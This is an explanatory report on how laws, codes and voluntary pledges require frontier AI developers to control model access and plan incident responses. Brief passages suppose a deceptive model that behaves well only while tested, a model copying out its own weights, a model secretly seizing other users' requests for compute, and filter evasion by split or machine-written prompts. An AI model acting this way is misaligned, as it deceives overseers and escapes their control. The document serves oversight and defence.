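# Mandatory access controls and incident response plans for frontier AI developers

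## Access controls, incident response plans and the ways of requiring them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Access controls are the rules and technical measures that determine who can reach a model and under what conditions. An incident response plan sets out in advance who makes which decisions when a model causes or threatens serious harm. Developers at first adopted such safeguards as they saw fit. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws for frontier developers, and the European Union issued a code of practice to accompany the AI Act, its general statute on artificial intelligence. The requirements differ considerably, but the differences are easy to miss because the same few terms ("plan", "framework", "available to the regulator") are used for quite different duties.

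### Who counts as a frontier developer

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from a broad body of data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. The definition includes "could" because a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too loose for a regulator to apply, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first approximation.

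Lawmakers have used training computation as a rough way to identify frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A company crosses it by starting such a training run, even if it never releases the model. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. Both thresholds are crude because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged.

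### Served models and copied weights

A developer's options for controlling access to a model depend on where its weights are. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up the model. Most commercial models stay on the developer's own computers or a cloud provider's, and customers use them through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. Because customers never hold the model, the developer can check who is making a request, keep a log, filter certain requests, block an account or withdraw the model altogether. A restriction of this kind on a model already in use is called a deployment correction.

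The developer loses these powers once somebody else has a copy of the weights. The holder needs suitable hardware, but running a model costs far less than training one. The developer may publish the weights, as with open-weight models that anyone may download, or someone may leak or steal them. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Meta had in effect used an allowlist, which gives access to approved users and refuses everyone else, and it worked only as long as every approved user kept the files private.

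Legal drafters have had to allow for copies of a model that its developer does not control. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined this as stopping training and stopping the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which excluded copies controlled by others. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) likewise ends a developer's security duties for a model once its weights are public.

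### Three layers of access control

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, uses the term "access control" for measures that govern who can use a model, which capabilities they can reach and how the model can interact with outside systems. These measures can usefully be sorted by whom they restrict.

Some of a developer's own staff and contractors can access the model's weights directly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks companies that sign it to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, to authorise only the people and software that need access, and to recheck those permissions at least every six months. An engineer who moves from the model team to the website team should therefore lose access by the next check. The code also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model used inside the company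 might copy out its own weights.

The next layer of access control covers outside customers. A developer can serve anyone, verify each customer's identity first (a know-your-customer check, as banks do), or serve only customers on an allowlist. The Frontier Model Forum describes a staged release that starts with a small group under strict monitoring, then expands to verified commercial customers, credentialed researchers, and finally the general public. For example, a company might let forty banks try a new model for two months before anyone else can sign up.

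A developer can also let everyone use a model but restrict particular abilities to vetted users. For example, the model would refuse to give an ordinary subscriber a working attack on a piece of software, but would help a security firm that has proved its identity and has permission to test the system in question. The Forum gives the example of verified researchers who receive a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, so that they can work on vaccines. Releasing a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted people or organisations is called trusted access. Its drawbacks are that identity checks reduce privacy and that the close monitoring that would reveal misuse may be unsuitable for customers who handle classified material.

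Related measures restrict the model rather than its users. Sandboxing, for instance, means running a model in a closed environment with limited access to networks, files and tools, so that it can do little damage if other safeguards fail.

The rules treat these layers differently. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. It does not list customer vetting as a separate required topic, although a developer may include vetting among the other safeguards it describes. The EU code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a suitable safety measure, but a developer may choose another instead.

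### Plans, reports, frameworks and security programmes

Suppose a paying customer uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Discussions of AI law often conflate four things at the developer that are relevant to such a break-in.

The developer wrote the safety framework before the model went on sale. It describes in general terms how the company assesses and limits severe risks, such as which safeguards a given level of hacking ability requires and who reviews them before a release. The security programme protects the weights and the company's systems from thieves and disloyal staff. In the hospital case, the programme may have worked perfectly, because the customer had a valid account and stole nothing from the developer.

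When staff learn of the break-in, they turn to the incident response plan, which should tell whoever is on duty what counts as a trigger, who may block the customer or restrict the model, and whom to call. Afterwards, the developer sends an incident report to an authority. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model.

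An incident can require a response even if the developer does not have to report it. Most categories of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 depend on death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so the state might never hear about a hospital break-in that hurt nobody. Under the EU code, a developer that learned of its model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach would have five days to report it.

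SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", so every published framework should contain something about response. But that description may be only a paragraph long, which is too little to manage an emergency with. The EU code asks for a security team to handle breaches, which covers intruders but not necessarily harm that a legitimate customer does with the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It proposes exercises and standard playbooks, with separate procedures for model providers, the organisations that deploy the models, and regulators.

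### How officials get to see a plan

The simplest approach is to require publication. SB 53 requires large developers to post their frameworks on their websites and to post any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An official can check that the document exists, that it covers the required topics, and that the company's visible conduct matches it. Attackers and competitors can read it too, so the law lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The working details of emergency procedures are likely to be redacted. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

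A filing requirement gives the authority a document without making it public. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* give the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Officials can then read the full framework before an incident occurs and compare it with those of other companies. How much an authority learns depends on what companies have to file. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement lists the company's identity, contact details and ownership. The department can learn from this whom to contact in an emergency, but not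 how the company would respond.

Under some rules, the company keeps the document in its files until an official asks for it. SB 1047 combined this approach with publication. The developer would have published a redacted safety protocol, sent the same version to the state's attorney general, and shown the attorney general the full text on request. An official with this power can read everything, but has to know there is something worth requesting, and requests take time in an emergency. Under the AI Act, each such request must specify its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, according to the European Commission's page *Article 91*. The EU code also lets developers wait to compile some of their records until the AI Office requests them. An official who receives a newly compiled file may find it hard to tell how much of the procedure existed on the day of the incident.

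To find out whether a plan works, someone has to visit the developer, ask the engineer on duty to demonstrate how to block an account, and compare the list of people with access to the weights against the login records. The US government has similar powers over dangerous germs and toxins. Under its Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues offer as a precedent, most people who hold the listed agents must register, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections. The nearest power in the EU's AI Act is narrower. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission may evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, using access to its API or source code. Such a test can reveal what the model does, but it would show little about how staff would behave in a crisis.

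An Illinois law of July 2026 requires frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit by a private auditor, a job that could have gone to a government inspector. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind in any US state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the audits begin in 2028 at the earliest, and that auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

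### From a promise to a licence

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished between self-regulation, mandates enforced by a supervisory authority, and licensing. Classifying the laws and bills since then requires slightly finer distinctions.

The range of ways to require access controls and incident response plans starts with the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make. A company that breaks its promise may lose some credibility, but the promise by itself doesn't give any official the power to fine it.

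A legislature can make such a promise enforceable once the company has published it. Under SB 53, as Kodama and Chen explain, the commitments in a published framework bind the developer, and a large developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer still chooses the wording, so it can limit these obligations by promising little.

Under a duty to have a plan, the company must address the subjects listed in the law, but it decides what to write about each. SB 53 also contains this duty and lists ten subjects that a framework must address.

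The state can go further and set the content of the plans. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and to describe in detail the conditions for doing so. The whole protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it, though the company would still have chosen the conditions for a shutdown. Legislatures can also hand the drafting to an agency. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. In the EU, the code supplies the detail for the statute's general duties. Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta has, must show the Commission that it complies with the statute by other adequate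 means.

Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy a regulator before it deploys a model widely, or even before it trains one, much as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. A regulator that finds the response plan inadequate can refuse the licence, whereas under an ordinary mandate it would usually have to seek a penalty later. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate.

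A single law can fall at several points on this scale. SB 53 lets a developer decide how to respond to an incident but sets the deadline for reporting it, which is generally 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Calling a law "mandatory" is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to ask five questions about each arrangement.

1. Whom does it cover? The answer can vary within one law. In California every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must publish a framework.
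2. What must the developer do? It may have to describe its approach, adopt a particular measure, or prove to someone else that the measure works.
3. Who writes the rule? The author may be the company itself, a legislature, an agency or, as with the EU code, a set of expert working groups.
4. Who sees the plan, how much of it, and before or after an incident?
5. What follows a breach? For a company right at California's revenue line, the maximum penalty for one violation comes to 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company that needed a licence could lose the right to offer the model at all.

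## The 2023 proposal for cutting off access when a deployed model proves dangerous

A developer that has lost control of a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, however good its incident response plan. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) therefore treated access control and incident response as parts of one task. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wrote mainly for frontier developers, with some recommendations for governments. Everything else they proposed depends on the developer keeping control over access, so they left out open-weight models.

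Little public work on the subject existed at the time. Researchers had concentrated on testing models before release. Several leading companies had made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared those pledges with cybersecurity methods and found significant gaps, including in monitoring and incident response after release.

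### Dangers that appear after release

O'Brien and colleagues expected testers to miss some dangers. Testing methods were immature, and nobody could try every use of a general-purpose model. Some problems would arise only when a model interacted with other software or models, or when determined attackers targeted it. A deceptive model might detect a test and behave well until the test ended. Other harms would build up gradually, for instance if job losses left a critical industry more vulnerable.

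A model can also become more capable after it has passed its tests, even if nobody changes its weights. Users may connect it to other software, find better ways of prompting it, or build it into an "agent", a program that lets the model plan and carry out a series of steps on its own. The developer may also release small updates without repeating the full assessment. In 2023 a new technique for using an existing model could spread much faster than a developer could build a new base model, which took months.

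Companies had already withdrawn faulty models. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it generated false information. Few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it.

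### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have options short of a shutdown so that a cautious response would be less disruptive. They sorted the possible responses by what the developer restricts: users, frequency of use, capabilities, uses, or the whole model.

A developer that knows who is misusing a model can block that person's account or internet address. If it does not know, it can switch to an allowlist, which cuts off unknown attackers and most customers but keeps selected users, such as an emergency service, connected. Both measures require identifying users, which is fairly easy for paying customers but harder for people who reach the model through another company's app, because that company would have to check identities and share the data.

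Frequency limits cap how many prompts a customer can send in an hour, how many calls the model can make to other software, or how many users or applications there can be in total. They suit harms that depend on volume, such as a flood of false news stories, but would do little to stop somebody who needs only one dangerous answer.

Restrictions on capabilities are better suited to that case. The developer can filter out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus. It can also reduce the amount of text the model can consider at once, stop the model from setting itself new goals, or stop customers from fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task). Training a dangerous ability out of the model is harder. O'Brien and colleagues noted that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying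 ability. Newer methods try to delete the knowledge itself, but a modest amount of fine-tuning may restore it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

The developer can also restrict what customers do with the model. It might forbid high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, offer versions built for one job, or cut off the model's access to the web. Banning applications works only if the developer knows what its customers are building, so O'Brien and colleagues paired the ban with know-your-customer checks.

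A shutdown can be more or less severe. The developer can take the current model off the market, and any older versions that may share the fault. It can cut the power to the machines that run the model, or destroy the model and its data. It can also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these measures. For example, a developer might let outside auditors fine-tune the full model while giving everyone else a version they can't fine-tune. Some restrictions have to work automatically, because a person who reviews a pathogen design after the model has sent it can't stop the user from reading it.

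### What the plan contains at each stage

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the outline of their process from a 2012 guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The process has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They suggested putting one team in charge, perhaps the security operations centre, which in many companies watches for attacks around the clock.

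Most of the written plan comes from the preparation stage, when the company works out how particular harms could come about and chooses a trigger and a response for each. In one of the paper's examples, a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires similar abilities. The company then calls an emergency meeting to decide whether to limit the model to safety-critical customers. Everyone else would go back to the previous generation until engineers had fixed the problem.

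The plan should also list the members of the response team and the decisions each is responsible for. Members may include engineers, lawyers, communications staff and outside experts. O'Brien and colleagues did not recommend a particular division of authority, but they described precedents for sharing it widely. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop it. Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects.

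One of the paper's scenarios shows why it matters who has the authority to shut a model down. A model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain more computing power. An automatic rule cuts off most customers once more than 3 percent of responses are unsatisfactory, but the strange behaviour continues among the essential customers who still have access. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody or something has hacked the system. While the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, the team leader checks the playbook, a set of instructions for specific kinds of incident, and shuts the model down without further permission.

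Plans also have to cover customers who would suffer from a sudden loss of service. These customers might fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to require such fallbacks and to give the developer the right to restrict the model. In some areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, they thought it might be wiser to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

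For the monitoring stage, the plan specifies which information the company collects, what sets off an alert and who receives it. Sources include repeated tests of the released model, automated checks of prompts and answers, user complaints, outside researchers and the press. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events such as an authorised security test. People learn to ignore alerts that go off too often, and an alert system that restricts the model automatically could cut off customers for no reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggested a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

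At the execution stage, staff judge how severe the incident is, contain it, and then fix the cause. Disabling the account of a user who is designing a pathogen may be enough to contain the incident. Once the user has circulated the design, it is too late for that, but wider restrictions can still stop other people from doing the same thing. The plan should list contacts at the relevant authorities, which in the United States include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for a cyberattack and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for a biological threat. It should also cover notifying other developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

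For recovery, someone must be responsible for deciding whether the model can return, after tests that ideally involve outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an extremely high bar for returning any model that had proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They also warned that ordinary service contracts often promise a minimum uptime, which could push a company to bring back a dangerous model too early unless the contract makes an exception for emergencies. Afterwards, the company investigates why its earlier risk assessment missed the problem and updates the plan.

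### A raised prompt limit, step by step

In the paper's first scenario, the fictional Company A has sold Model A for a long time without serious trouble. Customers ask for more prompts per hour, and the company raises the limit significantly. Some users have been experimenting with agents that used up the old hourly allowance within minutes and then had to wait. The higher limit makes these agents practical, and start-ups sell them to the public.

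Investigative journalists then discover that opposition forces have been using agents based on Model A to destabilise the government of a small country. It also emerges that a worldwide network of these agents, directed by unknown parties, has been using hacking and deceptive emails to hunt for trade secrets about US computer chips.

Company A's security team sees the news because it monitors journalism as a source of data. The team's manager alerts the head of security and arranges an emergency meeting. The company already has a playbook for cases in which users extend a model's abilities in dangerous new ways. After analysing the data, the team decides to reintroduce an hourly prompt limit for everyone except safety-critical customers already on an allowlist, such as emergency services and energy companies.

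The company tells its customers by email and on the website where they manage their access. It separately contacts safety-critical customers who were not on the allowlist, to discuss switching to other systems. It also informs CISA, the Frontier Model Forum and any AI regulator that exists by then. Over the next several months, it identifies the attackers, adds further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the limit.

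Nearly every step depends on something that the company has to arrange beforehand.

| Step | What the company needs in advance | What is likely to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the misuse | A team that follows outside reports as well as its own logs | Employees read the story, but nobody has the job of checking whether the new limit is involved |
| Calling the meeting | A known route from the security team to senior management | Staff lose time finding out who can make the decision |
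| Choosing a restriction | A playbook and tested controls | The company argues about its options, or shuts down the whole model because it has no finer control |
| Protecting essential services | An allowlist of safety-critical customers | The company either slows down emergency services or leaves the attackers' access unchanged while it checks customers |
| Imposing the limit | Contract terms that permit it | Customers demand that the company restore the service they paid for |
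| Informing others | Working contacts at agencies and other developers | Agencies and rivals learn of the problem late, perhaps from the press |
| Lifting the limit | Criteria for restoring service | Complaints and lost sales influence the date |

Company A has a plan but still does not do especially well. It could have examined what agents could do under a higher limit before raising it. Its allowlist is incomplete, so some safety-critical customers have to look for alternatives during an emergency. An attacker who can open many accounts can also easily evade an hourly limit on each account, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests identity checks that make opening many accounts difficult.

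An allowlist may not be safe either. In another of the paper's scenarios, somebody leaks a rival's powerful model, and attackers use it to write prompts that get past Company C's filters. Company C considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws its own model completely, so safety-critical customers have to fall back on less capable systems or human operators.

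### Reasons a company might hesitate

A developer that restricts a model loses revenue during the outage, and customers who switch to a competitor may not return. Its reputation may suffer when other companies' products that rely on the model stop working, and it may face legal claims if its contracts do not clearly allow it to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues expected these problems to grow as more people used models for more sensitive work.

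A company that restricts its model may be at a disadvantage if rivals keep selling similar ones, a problem that supporters of legislation also point to. Open models may soon reach the same level of ability, so a restriction might only delay the danger. Competition could also tempt companies to release models sooner and rely on fixing problems later. O'Brien and colleagues were unsure how strong this effect was, because they had seen some companies delay releases for safety tests and others rush them.

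The 2023 proposal includes several ways to reduce the cost to a company of cutting off access to a model. The company could offer customers an older model, explain the restriction, and give refunds or credits. Developers could also pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company forced to withdraw a model would recover part of the cost. The pool would need rules to keep out companies that took reckless risks at the others' expense.

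None of this fully protects customers. A contract can require a hospital software company to maintain a backup, but the company may neglect it or build one that does not work. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage. A developer therefore has to weigh the known harm of withdrawing the model against the uncertain harm of leaving it on. O'Brien and colleagues gave no method for doing this and listed the consequences of withdrawal as a subject for further research.

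### What governments could require

O'Brien and colleagues thought policymakers could help overcome companies' initial inertia by mandating preparation or setting standards for it. They pointed to several US precedents. Healthcare organisations had to have procedures for security incidents, and financial firms had to have written response plans. Applicants for nuclear plant operating licences had to submit emergency plans. Chemical facilities had to send security plans to a federal department, which could reject them.

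These precedents range from requiring only that a plan exist to requiring that a regulator approve its contents. O'Brien and colleagues did not choose among them for AI, but they suggested severe penalties for companies that failed to comply. They said it was unclear whether regulation could require developers of high-risk models to keep control over access, and wanted governments to study the question.

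Cloud companies could also enforce a restriction, because most large AI deployments run on their computers. They know who rents the machines and can switch the machines off. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that these companies might verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, such as more than 1,000 chips for three months, and proposed a direct line between cloud companies and law enforcement. Investigators would still have to work out which provider was hosting the model.

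O'Brien and colleagues based the proposal on analogies with other industries and on hypothetical scenarios, since no developer had yet handled a catastrophic incident they could learn from. They acknowledged that most of the practical work remained.

### NIST guidance since 2023

NIST has replaced the guide that inspired the four stages. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and companies usually recovered within a day or two. By 2025 incidents were frequent, and recovery often took weeks or months. The new guide divides the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three are part of a company's everyday risk management. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues also recommend that staff pass on lessons as soon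 as they learn them instead of waiting for a review at the end.

Much of the advice from Nelson and colleagues matches the 2023 proposal. They say a company's policy should state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down technology, and its plan should contain criteria for notifying regulators and the police. They also advise companies to run exercises and to consider letting outside providers contain certain attacks automatically.

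A company can decide in advance whether a containment measure is an emergency workaround to remove within hours, a temporary one to remove within, say, two weeks, or a permanent change. In the paper's first scenario, Company A's limit lasted for months, and nothing suggests that anyone had set an end date. A deadline for reviewing the limit would have helped customers plan.

The guide covers cybersecurity and is voluntary for private companies. Its definition of an incident includes violations of "acceptable use policies", which could be read to cover a customer who misuses a model, but all its examples involve attacks on computer systems or accounts. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which real incidents would justify new guidance, and what advice would suit cases where only the attacker uses AI.

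At the same NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Model theft would belong to the first category, and Company A's trouble with agents to the second. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Nearly three years after the 2023 proposal, NIST was still planning its recommendations for the type of incident in the proposal's first scenario.

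NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers a related subject. In comments of the same title, the think tank IST welcomed the draft's objective on monitoring and responding to misuse, and asked NIST to add ways of assessing whether detection and mitigation work over time. Consultation on the draft closed in March 2025, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no final version in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

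Another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, is relevant to customers who depend on a model. According to the National Law Review, it advises organisations to put AI-specific terms into their contracts and to include key suppliers in their incident planning. A bank that followed this advice would discuss a possible loss of service with its AI supplier in advance. NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026, when *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) appeared.

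### What developers now do

Several of the restrictions proposed in 2023 are now common. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes developers blocking or changing a model's answer, ending a user's session, sending a case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. Developers typically match the measure to the seriousness of the threat, much as O'Brien and colleagues recommended. Some automated filters can check an answer as the model writes it. Attackers can get around some of these filters by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it across several accounts, so companies may also keep logs and search them later for patterns.

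This evidence comes from the industry, and the Forum's report covers practices that its members are only researching as well as those they use. The report leaves out organisational security and risk governance. It describes which controls exist, but not who at a given company is authorised to shut down a model at night, or whether anyone has rehearsed doing so.

Written plans seem to have developed more slowly than the controls. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) compared the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the 2023 framework and found that none contained a clear, detailed plan for responding to incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop internal procedures for such incidents, including severe cases of users bypassing a model's safeguards, but gave no further details. The companies may have had fuller private plans, which outsiders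 could not check.

By 2026 more practical advice was available. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes a section on response plans. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends having a short-term containment plan for every AI system before it is deployed. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan covers what to do with the system in the meantime. It should name the decision-makers and offer guidance on when to watch an attacker and when to intervene.

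Practice still lagged behind the advice, at least among organisations that use AI. In a summary of his talk for the May 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that organisations were deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their response plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the same event, warned governments not to assume that requiring companies to report incidents would equip them to respond. The Forum's members have an interest in limiting reporting duties, but the distinction is sound. Company A could have reported the agents to a regulator promptly and accurately and still have had no allowlist to protect the emergency services.

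## Voluntary commitments from 2023 to September 2026

In July 2023, frontier developers made pledges to the White House, the first in a series of public promises. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues found these pledges weak on monitoring and incident response. In later rounds, more companies signed and promised to publish more about their safety work, but no company clearly promised to show a government its incident response plan.

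### Pledges in Washington, Bletchley Park and Seoul

Seven companies made the first set of promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their most specific promise on access concerned their own staff. They would protect unreleased weights by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", storing the weights securely and watching for insider threats. The promises did not cover which customers could use a model. Because the protections applied only to unreleased weights, a company could also publish a model for anyone to download without breaking its promise.

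The companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. They did not promise to have an incident response plan or to notify anyone if a model caused harm. They meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

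In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings, including the security of model weights and the prevention and monitoring of misuse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published answers. The request made the companies easier to compare, but a company could satisfy it by describing its existing practices.

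At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and set out "explicit processes" for a model that reached it. Companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. They could keep sensitive details from the public but were supposed to share them with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

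### From a test result to a restriction

METR proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. To write one, a company describes a plausible route to disaster, such as a small group trying to make a biological weapon, and then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that route significantly easier. In the version METR reviewed, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

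Staff test each new model against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company has to tighten security around the weights and add safeguards that keep the dangerous ability from people who might misuse it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability cannot go on sale until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. Most of these steps come before release, not in response to an incident.

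METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, records which of nine elements appeared in the policies of twelve companies. All twelve policies included safeguards for deployed models, and all but that of the South Korean company Naver included measures to protect model weights. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Incident response plans were not among the nine elements, so the comparison doesn't show how many companies had one. It also covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and METR was reviewing a type of document it had invented.

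### What companies promised to tell governments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes incident reporting and notices to governments as one of its 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

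| Company | Commitment to notify governments | Framework promised in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Report to authorities within the legal deadlines in California and the EU | Published |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body | Published |
| Google DeepMind | "Aim to share" information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Published |
| Meta | Give authorities summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of models, "as appropriate" | Published |
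| xAI | None found | Published |
| Mistral | None found | Signed, not published |
| Z.ai | None beyond Chinese rules on reporting unlawful content | Signed, not published |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | None beyond the same Chinese rules | Did not sign |

OpenAI's entry comes from its own survey answer. It cannot be a full account of the company's obligations, because California law already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it suggests that OpenAI had no general rule of its own beyond the legal minimum. The commitments by Google DeepMind and Meta are so heavily qualified that it would be hard to show that either company had broken them.

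For the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from 2025, OpenAI reported that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. It also said it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, reported that it could do the same within 12 hours. It said it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and contacts at government agencies, and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. This is close to the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, although Z.ai had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. A company's published documents can therefore be a poor guide to how ready it is, but nobody outside Z.ai has confirmed its answers.

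The expert panel also found that, at several companies, it was unclear who could stop a model. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, outsiders could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had not defined who made such decisions. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted companies to decide in advance who could stop a model.

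### Promises that companies weakened or missed

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a full framework for severe risks by December 2025. Six had published no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft and did not finish its framework until August.

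In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety tests. Google said this was because the release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of public transparency. The commitments did not specify when a model counted as deployed, and no official was responsible for deciding.

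In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed its commitment under that standard to exclude theft by certain insiders who already had access to systems that handle model weights. Anthropic described the change as minor. These insiders are difficult to stop, and the company kept other controls on insiders, but employees with this access are also the best placed to steal a model.

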